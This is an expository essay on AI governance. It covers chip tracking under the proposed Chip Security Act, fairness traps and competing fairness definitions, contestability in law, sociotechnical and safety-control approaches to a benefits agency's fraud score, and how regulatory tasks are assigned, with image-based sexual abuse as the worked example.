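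Reuel and colleagues don't claim that governance should rely mainly on technology. They describe many of the tools as speculative and warn against "techno-solutionism", the habit of relying on technical fixes for social problems. They also note that hardware built to monitor the largest AI projects could be used to spy on legitimate users. Their four targets leave out organisational processes because they consider the difficulties there mostly non-technical. The recruiter's workload would therefore fall largely outside the field.

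### Tracking chips

Chips are probably the most favourable case for technical safeguards. They are physical objects, relatively few companies make advanced ones, and the rule is simple because it depends on whether a chip is in a permitted country. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University says that large-scale smuggling undermines US export controls, and its *Tracking AI Chips* describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing those controls.

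One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it can't be more than 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

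The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia began requiring emerging cloud companies outside the United States to run Nvidia's location-checking software. The system covers more than 100,000 chips and uses reply times and server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

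That largely answers the objection that tracking is infeasible. But it doesn't show that tracking would stop a determined smuggler, who has more reason than an ordinary customer to tamper with the software. A location check also doesn't reveal who is renting the chip over the internet. When a check shows that a chip is in the wrong country, someone still has to investigate and impose a penalty.

The bill does not rely entirely on technology. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 defines a "chip security mechanism" to include periodic on-site audits as well as software and hardware. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating items before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection doesn't require any. If officials choose audits,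 the safeguard's effectiveness will depend on how the inspections are scheduled.

Researchers are also looking for controls at other stages. *Beyond Training* (2026) classifies ways to govern AI at inference, when a trained model answers requests. Controls on chips and models appeal especially to people who think the most capable models are hazardous wherever anyone uses them, a view others dispute.

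### Five ways to leave out the setting

Fairness is much harder than location to build into a machine. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, criticised computer scientists who were trying to do so. Programmers learn to treat a component as a black box, defined by what goes in and what comes out, and to ignore everything around it. Selbst and colleagues call this an error where fairness is concerned, because fairness belongs to a whole system, such as criminal justice, and not to a tool inside it. They describe five forms of the error, which they call traps:

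- The framing trap is modelling too little of the system. A tool that scores defendants may come with a guarantee about racial disparity, but the guarantee can fail if judges follow some scores and ignore others.
- The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it doesn't suit. Light bulbs and generators designed in France failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for the electricity.
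- The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the whole of a social concept. Under a US guideline, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, but in law this is only a first step. The employer may still show that its test is necessary for the job.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how people change their behaviour when a technology arrives. When two similar hospitals acquired CT scanners, the machines became part of an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who could interpret the results.
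- The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must involve technology. If defendants miss hearings because they can't afford the journey, paying their bus fare may help more than predicting who will miss one.

The framing trap can have serious consequences. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 20% of defendants in each of two racial groups. The judge follows every recommendation for the first group but releases half of the people flagged in the second. The court then detains 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, even though the tool recommended detention at the same rate for both.

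The three-minute rule for job applications has similar problems. The software can measure how long a file is open, but it can't detect whether the recruiter is reading it or answering her email. If she reads all 300 files for three minutes each, the job takes 15 hours instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes. A hospital that gives her no extra time makes her likely to look for a way around the rule.

These traps are warnings, and Selbst and colleagues don't measure how often safeguards fall into them. They want computer scientists to keep trying, and they recommend that designers include at least one social element in the system they model, such as the judge's response to the score. This would improve many safeguards, but reasonable people can still want different kinds of fairness, which is the difficulty behind the formalism trap.

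### Two kinds of equality

Suppose a court uses software to predict which defendants will miss their hearings if released. There are two groups of 1,000 defendants. The base rate, meaning the share who would miss a hearing, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the software correctly flags 80% of those who would miss a hearing (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 20% of those who would attend (the false-positive rate).

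| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss a hearing | 500 | 200 |
| Would attend | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| All flagged | 500 | 320 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

The software has the same error rates in both groups, yet a flag is right 80% of the time in group A and only 50% of the time in group B. This is because the odds that a flag is right equal the group's starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. That ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, in both groups. Group A starts at even odds, so the odds that a flag is right are 4 to 1, while group B starts at 1 to 4, which gives even odds.

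A flagged defendant from group B could fairly complain that the court is treating a flag no more reliable than a coin toss as a serious warning. The programmer could respond by making the test stricter for group B. If the software still caught 160 of the 200 people who would miss a hearing but wrongly flagged only 40 of the other 800, its flags would be right 80% of the time in both groups. But 5% of the reliable people in group B would be wrongly flagged, compared with 20% in group A. A reliable defendant from group A could then complain that her group membership makes her four times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

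Code can enforce equal error rates or equally trustworthy flags across groups, but it can't settle which of these a court owes to defendants. A dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants in the United States. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was fair because it was equally accurate across groups. Selbst and colleagues argue that the choice between conflicting definitions of fairness can't be made mathematically and should depend on the setting. A false positive in a CV screen may lead to an unnecessary interview, while in a criminal court it may keep someone in jail.

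Better technology would reduce the conflict but can't eliminate it while the base rates differ and the software still makes mistakes. If the false-positive rate fell to 1% in both groups and the true-positive rate stayed at 80%, flags would be right about 99% of the time in group A and 95% in group B. The base rates may also be disputed, since group A's 50% rate of missed hearings may partly reflect how police and courts have treated its members.

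### Rules that nobody can argue with

If code cannot settle such questions, somebody has to decide them, and the people affected may want to challenge the decision. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that written law makes this possible in a way that built-in rules don't. *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, from her computational law research project COHUBICOL, sets out the argument. Printing separated lawmakers from their readers, so a legislature can't control how people in distant places or later decades understand its words. Because somebody has to interpret those words, people can argue for different interpretations, and an independent court has to settle the dispute.

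A rule in software takes effect without anyone interpreting it first. Suppose an applicant for the nursing job has no nursing licence. The recruiter can see this in ten seconds, but the software still makes her wait three minutes. Under a written duty to give every application proper consideration, the recruiter could argue that ten seconds was enough for this one. COHUBICOL goes further and denies that a norm is law if nobody can contest it in court, calling it discipline, management or administration instead.

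Hildebrandt still sees a role for technology. She distinguishes "legal by design", which automates compliance with a legal rule, from "legal protection by design", which builds the ability to contest decisions into the technology and gives the public a say in its design. Under the second approach, a hospital might let the recruiter override the three-minute rule if she recorded a reason, and show rejected applicants how to challenge the result.

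The argument is strongest for rules whose exceptions nobody can list in advance, and weaker for chip tracking, where there is less to interpret. Hildebrandt's comparison can also make written law look better than it is. Mobley has the right to contest what happened to him, but more than three years after he sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminated. For people who can't afford a lawsuit, a safeguard that works automatically may help more than a right to contest what happened.

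### Who answers for the code

Some legal theorists fear that technology will make such arguments obsolete, and William Lucy has written of the "death of law". Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, reply that code mostly changes whom the law addresses. The golf club's fine for leaving the path guided golfers, but with the new carts, rules have to guide the people who design and control the carts. Those people can still break the law, and a court can hold them responsible.

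Ződi and Bódig also think that the contrast between law and code relies on an old-fashioned picture of law. Much modern law already tells people in detail what to do, such as fitting a building with a particular kind of fire alarm, and leaves little to argue about in court. Such rules are easy to turn into checklists and then into software. Governments have reason to do this because voters want more regulation than officials have the money or expertise to enforce. Even "by design" rules usually combine technical and organisational measures. Data protection by design, which the GDPR requires, can mean installing certain software and limiting who may have the key to the server room.

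Ződi and Bódig see the practical problem as balancing different ways of controlling behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act attempts this by requiring online platforms to give reasons for their decisions and run a complaints system, while largely letting them decide how much free expression their own rules allow. The platforms enforce those rules mainly through code, and courts intervene only occasionally. Ződi and Bódig warn that nothing guarantees that public authorities will keep a reasonable balance.

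This is a good answer to the claim that code is replacing law, though most of the evidence comes from European regulation of platforms. Ződi and Bódig also acknowledge that they say more about what encourages the spread of code than about what holds it back. The answer is less reassuring for the people the code affects. If a faulty setting removes a nurse from the shortlist, the designer may well have broken a legal duty, but the nurse can't rely on that duty unless she finds out that the setting exists.

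## The view that the whole arrangement must be governed

Perhaps nobody at the hospital has the job of telling the nurse about that faulty setting. Scholars who want to govern the whole arrangement look for gaps like this, which can arise between a law, a program and a workplace even when each is sound on its own. These scholars come from law, safety engineering and social science, and they agree more about the problem than about how to fix it.

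### The argument they share

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. What an AI system does to people depends on how the software, its users and the rules around it interact.
2. Each part can therefore pass its own test while the combination causes harm.
3. A regulator who examines the parts one at a time will miss that harm.
4. So regulation should address the combination and give duties to everyone who shapes it.

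Suppose a benefits agency uses a score to flag possibly fraudulent claims. The score flags 400 claims a month and half of them prove fraudulent, which is the accuracy the agency ordered. The investigators close 250 cases a month, which is their target. The agency suspends payments during an investigation, as the law allows. But every month the score flags 150 more claims than the investigators can close. After six months 900 claims are waiting, and about 450 of them belong to people who did nothing wrong. Anyone who joins the queue then will go without money for more than three and a half months.

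Separate audits of the software, the staff and the legal procedure would find no fault. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises AI regulation for treating risk as an attribute of a system, and the agency example shows why that can be misleading. An agency with 60% more investigators would have no queue using the same score, so a single risk rating for the software would not be accurate for both agencies.

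The fourth step changes who is responsible. Chen and Metcalf argue that developers remain responsible for a product after somebody deploys it. In the benefits agency, the vendor, the managers and the legislature would share responsibility: the vendor for a score that flags more claims than the staff can handle, the managers for the staffing, and the legislature for letting payments stop in the meantime. In 2023, committees of the European Parliament proposed, more modestly, that standards under the AI Act should take account of "sociotechnical aspects" as well as risks to fundamental rights and the environment. The proposal failed, and as Chen and Metcalf point out, the final text focuses on technical standards.

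### Regulating sociotechnical change

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, thinks lawyers should speak of "adjusting law and regulation for sociotechnical change" rather than start by asking how to regulate a technology. They would then ask whether and how existing law should change once people can make and do new things and organise themselves in new ways. Leenes (2026) takes up her proposal in *Regulating the new*, a textbook for law students at Tilburg University, and illustrates it with the railways.

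No one could have predicted the need for time zones or competition law from the design of a locomotive, which might have suggested only rules for boilers and brakes. Trains needed a shared and precise time, but towns had kept their own by the sun. Buffalo at one point had three official times and Pittsburgh had six. Cheap freight helped sugar, tobacco and oil companies become national monopolies. Railways also changed war. Prussia surprised Austria by using them to move 197,000 men and 55,000 horses to the front.

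This example looks easier in hindsight than it was. Leenes admits that telling regulators to look at the context of use doesn't tell them what to look for there. With a self-driving car, the colour and the number of wheels are irrelevant and the absence of a driver probably matters, but somebody has to explain why.

Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, offer one way to do that. They want lawyers to stop arguing about whether a technology is exceptional, the dispute that Easterbrook's law of the horse began, and to look for familiar kinds of legal uncertainty in new circumstances. They distinguish three:

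- **Application uncertainty** concerns whether and how existing law applies. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, as Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes, which leaves the status of a crewless one unclear.
- **Normative uncertainty** arises when the law applies but may not achieve its aims, because it covers too little or too much, or because the aims themselves have shifted. Chesterman's example of overreach is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984. Read literally, it threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse.
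- **Institutional uncertainty** concerns which body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to apply or update the law. Workday raised this kind when it argued that only Congress could extend discrimination law to software vendors.

Crootof and Ard then ask lawmakers to notice whether they favour a permissive or a precautionary approach while the uncertainty lasts. A permissive approach lets the technology go ahead, so the people it harms have to campaign for a rule, while a precautionary approach requires those who hope to profit from it to campaign for permission. The two groups are rarely equally good at campaigning. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise against a rule that is too strict more easily than thousands of scattered benefit claimants can organise to obtain a missing one. Where that is so, an early mistake of being too permissive will probably last longer than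 one of being too strict.

### Maas's chain and his six problems

Matthijs Maas has developed this approach furthest for AI, most fully in his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. He describes AI as a chain, or "sociotechnical stack", of four layers, which Rayón-Viña (2026) sets out in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*. Techniques are the algorithms and methods. Capabilities are the functions those techniques make possible, which can assist or replace human work. Applications put the capabilities to use in a particular field. Impacts are the resulting changes in people's behaviour, relationships and power.

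For a driverless taxi, the techniques include programs that learn to recognise objects in camera images. The capability is driving through traffic without a person at the wheel. A taxi service in Arizona is one application, and a service in Utrecht would be another. Leenes thinks Utrecht would be much harder because cyclists there appear suddenly. The impacts might include fewer crashes and fewer jobs for drivers.

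Maas wants regulators to think mainly about impacts. A rule aimed at a technique tends to miss its target, since the programs that recognise cyclists are similar to those that read X-rays. Yet for the most advanced AI, according to Chesterman, Maas would focus on capabilities, one layer above techniques and two short of impacts. David Collingridge's dilemma, which Maas draws on, explains the difference. Early intervention is easy but poorly informed, while later intervention is better informed but difficult. A city can see how driverless taxis affect its buses before responding, but a government that feared a catastrophe would not want to wait for the impacts. The chain therefore describes the options well, but the choice of layer depends on how bad and how reversible the harm could be.

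Rules for impacts also have to fit the kind of problem. In *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* Maas identified six "problem logics" that recur in different fields, and he kept them in the book. Each is a way of understanding what is wrong, and each points towards different remedies. Applied to driverless taxis, they look like this:

| Problem logic | What kind of problem it is | Example | A fitting response |
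|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical challenges | The technology threatens rights or values, perhaps while working as intended | The taxis' cameras film everyone on the street | Limits on keeping and sharing footage |
| Security threats | Someone attacks the technology or uses it to attack others | A hacker stops hundreds of taxis and blocks the roads | Security testing and criminal penalties |
| Safety risks | The technology causes accidents that nobody intended | A taxi fails to recognise a cyclist who has fallen over | Approval tests and crash reporting |
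| Structural changes | The technology alters the choices open to people, including people who never use it | Cheap rides draw passengers off the buses, and the city cuts routes | Road pricing and transport planning |
| Common benefits | People could share a benefit but may fail to secure it without cooperation | Blind people could travel alone, but companies serve only the richest districts | Duties to serve the whole city |
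| Governance disruption | The technology unsettles the law itself, or the way officials make and enforce it | A rule forbids drivers to leave a car unattended, and the taxi has no driver | New duties for the taxi company |

The list helps officials avoid too narrow a view of the problem. An official who thought only about accidents would approve a taxi that never crashed, without considering the bus routes. But the list doesn't rank the problems, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, keeping all of the taxi's footage would help crash investigators, but people on the pavement would prefer that none were kept.

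Maas divides governance disruption, the least familiar of the six, into three processes. In development, AI exposes gaps that lawmakers have to fill, as with the unattended car. In displacement, automated systems take over work that legal officials used to do. In destruction, a body of law decays, either because political interests block its revision or because people use AI to undermine it, for instance by manipulating opinion about elections.

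Hopster and Maas (2023) argue in *The technology triad* that values, technology and regulation shape one another. For example, if driverless taxis made fatal crashes rare, people might stop tolerating the number that human drivers cause. An arrangement that was good enough when a city approved it could then fall short even though nobody had changed it.

Rayón-Viña praises the framework but doubts that many public administrations could use it. They would need skilled analysts and close cooperation between departments, and Maas doesn't explain in detail how they would build that capacity or who would pay for it. A city transport office with one lawyer would probably carry out only the kind of analysis it already knows, rather than all six.

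### Safety as control

Safety engineers work on a smaller scale, one process at a time. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies accidents where nothing breaks. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, their sensors briefly signalled contact with the ground, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew the sensors could give such signals, but the written requirements, which the software met, didn't mention them.

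Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a whole system, not of any one component. She treats it as a control problem, in which a person or device must keep a process within safe limits and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, applied her approach to AI in 2022. He argues that no choice about a model or algorithm can by itself make an AI system safe, because hazards also arise from the setting, the people affected and the institutions involved.

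In Leveson's terms, a controller acts on a process and learns from feedback how the process is going. A simple version for the benefits agency has two controllers, one above the other:

```
AGENCY MANAGERS
   |  targets, staffing,          ^  monthly reports,
   v  cut-off for the score       |  complaints, audits
CASEWORKER
   |  suspend, continue           ^  fraud score, documents,
   v  or restore payment          |  phone calls, appeals
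PAYMENTS TO THE CLAIMANT
```

The fraud score is only one source of feedback that influences what the caseworker believes about a claim, and the caseworker acts on that belief. If the agency let the software suspend payments by itself, the software would replace the caseworker as controller. A fuller diagram would add the ministers and legislators who set the agency's budget and powers.

An analyst starts with the losses that the agency wants to prevent, such as a family's eviction or the theft of public money. She then looks for hazards, the conditions that could lead to those losses. One is that a person who is entitled to benefits has no income. Next she takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For suspending a payment, they are:

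1. **The controller doesn't take the action when it is needed.** A thief has redirected a claimant's benefits to another bank account, and the caseworker lets the payments continue.
2. **The controller takes the action when it is unsafe.** The caseworker suspends an honest claimant because the score reacted to an address she shares with a stranger.
3. **The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The caseworker suspends the payment before the letter asking for documents has arrived.
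4. **The action stops too soon or lasts too long.** The claimant has proved her entitlement, but nobody restores the payment.

A test of the score's accuracy would be relevant mainly to the first two. It would not detect a slow postal service or a forgotten suspension, though either could leave a family without rent money.

The analyst then asks why a sensible caseworker might do any of these things. Often, part of the reason is missing feedback. Suppose the agency counts how many suspensions lead to a finding of fraud, but never hears from honest claimants who gave up and borrowed from relatives. Its caseworkers will believe that suspensions do little damage, and the monthly reports will seem to confirm this. The analyst can turn each problem of this kind into a requirement for a specific party, which divides duties more exactly than declaring everyone responsible for the outcome. For example,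 the vendor could be required to show which facts triggered a flag, and the managers to make every suspension lapse after two weeks unless a caseworker renews it.

The analysis also goes out of date. Janssen, another Delft scholar, describes an organisation's use of AI as a complex adaptive system, in which people, policies, data and software keep changing in response to one another. Claimants learn which answers attract attention, and caseworkers who were wary of the score at first may accept it without question a few months later.

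Leveson's method has two limits that matter for a benefits agency. It lists ways to fail without estimating how often each will occur, so managers who can fix only three of them need another way to choose. It also works best when everyone wants the same thing, as when the pilot, the airline and the passengers all want the aircraft to land safely. A minister who has promised to be tough on fraud may accept some wrongful suspensions to keep that promise, and the claimants had no part in that decision. A well-designed control loop could help the minister carry out this policy very efficiently.

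### Who gains and who bears the cost

Scholars who study power start their analysis with that minister. Chen and Metcalf give policymakers three questions to ask about any AI system, and policymakers would learn something different about the benefits agency from each one.

They first ask what systems surround the technology. The answer would include much of what a safety engineer would put in the control loop, as well as informal work that isn't in any procedure. In a hospital case they describe, nurses ended up doing most of the work with a diagnostic tool designed mainly with doctors in mind.

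They next ask what problem the technology can solve. If most of the agency's overpayments come from honest mistakes on a thirty-page form, a fraud score might predict who will make those mistakes, but a shorter form would prevent them. Chen and Metcalf think US lawmakers skipped this question when they required home-care aides to log their work in a tracking app.

Finally, they ask about inequalities of power. Somebody decided to look for lost public money among benefit claimants rather than, say, firms that underpay their taxes. The agency receives the savings when the score is right, while an error leaves the claimant without the benefit. A claimant who can't afford to wait for an appeal also has less influence than the vendor over how the agency sets the cut-off.

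Chen and Metcalf's main example of this last question comes from AI safety work. OpenAI wanted its language model GPT-3 to produce less toxic text, and built tools to recognise and remove it. The tools had to be trained on labelled examples, so OpenAI hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya, where poorly paid workers read and labelled material that included sexual abuse, violence and racist hate speech. Users were shown less of this material because the workers had read and labelled it. A test of the model's outputs would have shown a clear improvement. A control loop drawn around the chatbot and its users would have shown the same, because it would have left out the workers.

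The case shows that a safeguard can move harm to people who have little say, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should have left the toxic text alone. Higher pay, counselling and shorter shifts might have reduced the harm to the workers while keeping the benefit to users. These changes fit the remedies Chen and Metcalf prefer, which are unions and labour law enforcement as well as rules about data and fairness. Their account is less helpful for measurement. They find power in capital, infrastructure, public debate, surveillance and much else, so an investigator who looks for it will always find it. To learn about a particular agency, she would need narrower questions, such as how long a wrongly suspended claimant waits and who can shorten the wait.

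### Where the three approaches conflict

Chesterman's criticism of Maas mostly concerns the word "we", which appears more than 400 times in a book of about 600 pages, often in sentences about what "we" should do about AI. Chesterman replies that people's need for global governance doesn't explain why the states and companies with power would create it. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only seven countries, all rich, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred had joined none. Rayón-Viña likewise finds that Maas says too little about who would win and lose from each reform.

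This objection applies less to Crootof and Ard, whose account of permissive and precautionary approaches is about which group has to campaign. Leenes is also alert to it, observing that when Uber and the developers of self-driving cars called for new regulation, they meant regulation that would suit them. Still, scholars of sociotechnical change can finish their analysis by recommending a better law without asking who will draft it, which is what scholars of power want to know.

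Safety engineers and scholars of power disagree about how much information the agency should collect on claimants. An engineer trying to prevent wrongful suspensions would like better feedback, which might mean up-to-date records of each claimant's earnings, household and travel. A scholar of power would see this as surveillance of people who can't refuse it. Both want honest claimants to keep their income, and sometimes one design will satisfy both. If the agency kept paying until an investigator reached a decision, it could tolerate less accurate records. But it would also keep paying some fraudulent claims for months, and the engineer also counts the theft of public money as a loss.

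Legal scholars and safety engineers can also disagree about whether there is a problem. Suppose the statute clearly permits suspension during an investigation, the legislature meant it to, and the agency is plainly the right body to decide. Crootof and Ard's three kinds of uncertainty might then all be absent, but a safety engineer would still find about 450 honest people without an income. The engineer's findings would apply to one agency with one queue, though. Bennett Moses has a point when she asks for a general account of law and technology alongside such specific studies, since legislators can't write a statute for every office.

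### What the argument proves

The benefits agency could stop its queue from growing by raising the cut-off so that the score flagged only 250 claims a month, or by hiring enough investigators to close 400 cases. The 900 people already in the queue would still need extra help. The agency could instead keep paying claimants until it reached a decision, which would remove the hardship but wouldn't shorten the queue.

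Each of these changes alters one part of the arrangement, the first technical, the second organisational and the third legal. Finding the fault required looking at the whole arrangement, but it can be corrected without regulating all of it. The fourth step of the shared argument therefore conflates two claims, that regulators should study the whole arrangement and that they should regulate all of it. The earlier steps support the first claim well but the second only in part.

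The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* is closer to the more modest claim. It finds many criticisms of model-centric governance compelling, but mainly objects that officials have no good way to compare the places where they could intervene, including data, models, applications and policies. On this approach, a regulator would study the whole arrangement to decide which part to intervene in.

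The first three steps show that a good model, procedure or law may not be enough, but they don't show that these parts are unimportant. If only 5% of the score's flags were correct, 95 of every 100 people investigated would be honest, and no staffing plan would make that sensible. Chen and Metcalf accept that the parts matter, since they want sociotechnical analysis to complement technical work.

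Sometimes governing one part of the arrangement is enough for a particular purpose. A rule that payments continue until a decision protects honest claimants from the queue, however badly the score performs. Chesterman makes a broader claim of this sort about law, that states can uphold norms against bias and requirements for safety by making existing human rights and product liability law apply to AI. He thinks the world lacks red lines for AI that nobody could control or contain, and enough transparency to trace a system's actions back to a person, company or state. The evidence from *Mobley* suggests that applying existing law is harder than Chesterman's word "merely" implies, but his view is consistent with everything in the first two steps.

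The shared argument also doesn't establish which combinations are good enough. Suppose five features of the agency's arrangement matter: the cut-off, the staffing, the suspension rule, the letters and the appeals process. If each has four realistic settings, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible arrangements. The agency can't try them all, and if the features interact, it can't find the best arrangement by choosing the best setting for each feature separately. It can compare a few arrangements, as the Tavistock researchers did with coal faces, but it must first decide how many wrongful suspensions it will accept for each fraud it prevents.

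Spreading duties also carries a risk. If the vendor, managers and caseworkers all have a general duty to avoid wrongful suspensions, each can blame the others, as the hospital and its software vendor could over the recruiter's forty seconds. A duty to restore a payment within two days of receiving the right documents is narrower and much harder to shift to someone else.

### Where the system ends

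If an arrangement includes everything that affects the outcome, it seems to have no boundary, and no regulator can inspect all of it. The fraud score depends on payroll data from employers, and the vendor's servers depend on the electricity grid. Rents determine whether a missed payment leads to eviction, and voters' views about fraud affect what the minister promises.

*Governing Hyperobjects* makes this objection to AI regulation in general. It borrows the term "hyperobject" from Morton for something so large in space and time, and so entangled with other systems, that people can't perceive or control it as a whole. Modern regulation assumes that its targets are observable, bounded and controllable. According to the paper, AI is none of these, which would be as much of a problem for regulating arrangements as for regulating models.

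Defenders reply that the harm being studied determines the system's boundary. An investigator starts with a loss and traces whatever contributes to it. If an honest family loses its income, the system includes the score, the caseworker, the suspension rule, the letters and the appeals. If labelling toxic text harms workers' mental health, the system includes an outsourcing firm's contracts and shift patterns but not the benefits agency. Two investigators can therefore both be right when they draw different boundaries around the same software.

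Working backwards could still go on for ever, since every cause has its own causes. Leveson advises counting whatever the designers have some control over as part of the system and treating the rest as its environment. Landlords belong to the environment because the agency can't make them more patient, but it still has to plan for them, for instance by ensuring that no suspension lasts beyond the next rent day.

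This reply works well for a harm that somebody can name in advance, but it is open to abuse because whoever chooses the harm also chooses the boundary. An agency that listed fraudulent payments as its only loss could draw the system's boundary to leave out wrongful suspensions. Claimants would need a say while the list of losses is still open, and on this point the scholars of power improve on the engineers' method.

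Unexpected harms are another difficulty. A city that drew its boundary around road accidents would leave out the bus routes, and might notice only after cutting them. It could then redraw the boundary, but some of the damage would already be done.

The reply is weakest for diffuse harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people see and read. These harms have no obvious end to their list of causes, and *Governing Hyperobjects* has a strong case here. But widespread effects may still come from the decisions of a few actors. Chesterman points out that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States have considerable power over those companies, their markets and the supplies they need.

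## How scholars turn the idea into regulatory design

An investigator can decide where a system ends by choosing a harm, but a regulator still has to decide who should do what about that harm. Scholars differ mainly over how much a government can know and do for itself. Some would divide the work among the agencies, companies and charities that already understand a particular harm. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks governments know too little about advanced AI for this division of work to be enough. She would have governments build registers and license private regulators.

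### From a harm to a list of tasks

Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang set out a method in their essay on AI risk governance, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in March 2026. They think AI developers and government safety institutes tend to work in the wrong direction. An engineer picks a hazard, such as a model's ability to write malicious code, imagines how it could lead to harm, and adds safeguards to the model. Every company can reduce the hazards in its own component this way without anyone checking whether fewer people are harmed.

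They compare this with the response to Hurricane Katrina. After the levees around New Orleans broke, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Someone who starts from the deaths rather than the broken levees will look at public services as well as flood control.

Their method has four steps:

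1. Name the harm to prevent.
2. Map the technical and organisational parts that produce it, including bodies outside the AI supply chain.
3. Choose where to intervene, preferring measures that prevent the harm over measures that only make one component less hazardous.
4. Give each task to whoever is best fitted to do it.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, give policymakers similar advice. They expect a policy to work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. They also warn that there are "few free lunches", which is easy to forget when a map shows a helpful intervention at every point.

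For the last step, Mulligan, Marda and Wang borrow from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who in 2009 studied how companies, campaigners and states set standards for labour rights and the environment in global production. Abbott and Snidal looked for four competencies:

- **Independence** is freedom from the interests of the people whose conduct is in question.
- **Representativeness** is a credible claim to speak for those affected.
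- **Expertise** includes knowledge of the values at stake as well as technical knowledge.
- **Operational capacity** is the staff, money and access needed to carry out the task.

Abbott and Snidal found that no single private actor combined capacity, technical knowledge, independence and broad representation. Companies usually have the capacity and much of the technical knowledge. But they lack independence, which matters most when someone has to monitor them, and they represent few people beyond those with an economic stake in the business. A victims' charity may have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Mulligan, Marda and Wang therefore expect most tasks to need a combination of actors, and they object to laws that leave developers and deployers to assess their own risks alone.

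The competencies are a useful checklist, but they don't show how to trade one off against another. If an independent charity can review 50 cases a week and a company can review 50,000, a regulator has to decide how much independence to give up for speed. Splitting the task is often sensible, with the charity setting the standard and the company applying it.

### What changes when a machine takes over

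The map also has to show what happens when software takes over a job. Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of technology ethics, developed "handoff" analysis, in which the analyst compares the whole system before and after the change and looks for work, power and harm that have moved elsewhere. They developed it to challenge the common assumption that a program does what a person used to do and everything around it stays the same.

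Suppose the benefits agency replaces the telephone interviews it uses to determine eligibility with software that checks claimants' documents against each other. An interviewer could notice that a claimant had misunderstood a question and correct the form during the call. After the handoff, the same mistake looks like an inconsistency between two documents, and the claimant has to find and fix it herself, probably on appeal. Comparing the software's accuracy with the interviewers' would miss this change, because helping claimants was never part of the interviewers' job description.

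Fake sexual images are another example. Making a convincing one used to take time and skill with photo-editing software, but image models have reduced the need for both. The victim now has more to do, because she has to find the copies and ask each website to remove them.

### Image-based sexual abuse

Mulligan, Marda and Wang demonstrate their method on the making and sharing of intimate images, real or fake, without the consent of the people shown. They identify harms in datasets that contain such images, in models that produce images of identifiable people, and in the circulation of images online. In September 2024 the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises from companies involved at several of these stages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 added legal duties for those who publish or host the images.

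| Point of intervention | Who acts | What they contribute | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Dataset developers, with organisations that help victims | Developers have operational capacity; the organisations have expertise, independence and representativeness | Voluntary: source data responsibly, keep abusive images out, and remove nude images from the training data of some models |
| Model outputs | Model developers, with victims' groups and outside auditors | Developers have operational capacity; the groups know what counts as abuse; auditors add independence | Voluntary: stress-test models repeatedly and correct what the tests find |
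| Hosting | Platforms, at a victim's request | Platforms have operational capacity; victims know what they consented to | Legal: remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Payment | Payment companies | Operational capacity, because they can cut off the money | Voluntary: help detect and limit payments to businesses that produce, solicit or publish the images |

The training-data row is the best example of the method. If a dataset's creator removes the images, every model later trained on it benefits, whereas a developer that cleans only its own copy leaves the next developer to repeat the work. But the creator can't tell from a photograph whether the woman in it agreed to its publication, so it needs help from organisations that victims trust. Mulligan, Marda and Wang suggest StopNCII and *Take It Down*, a service run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children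 for images taken before a person turned 18. These services turn a reported image into a digital fingerprint that other companies can use to recognise copies.

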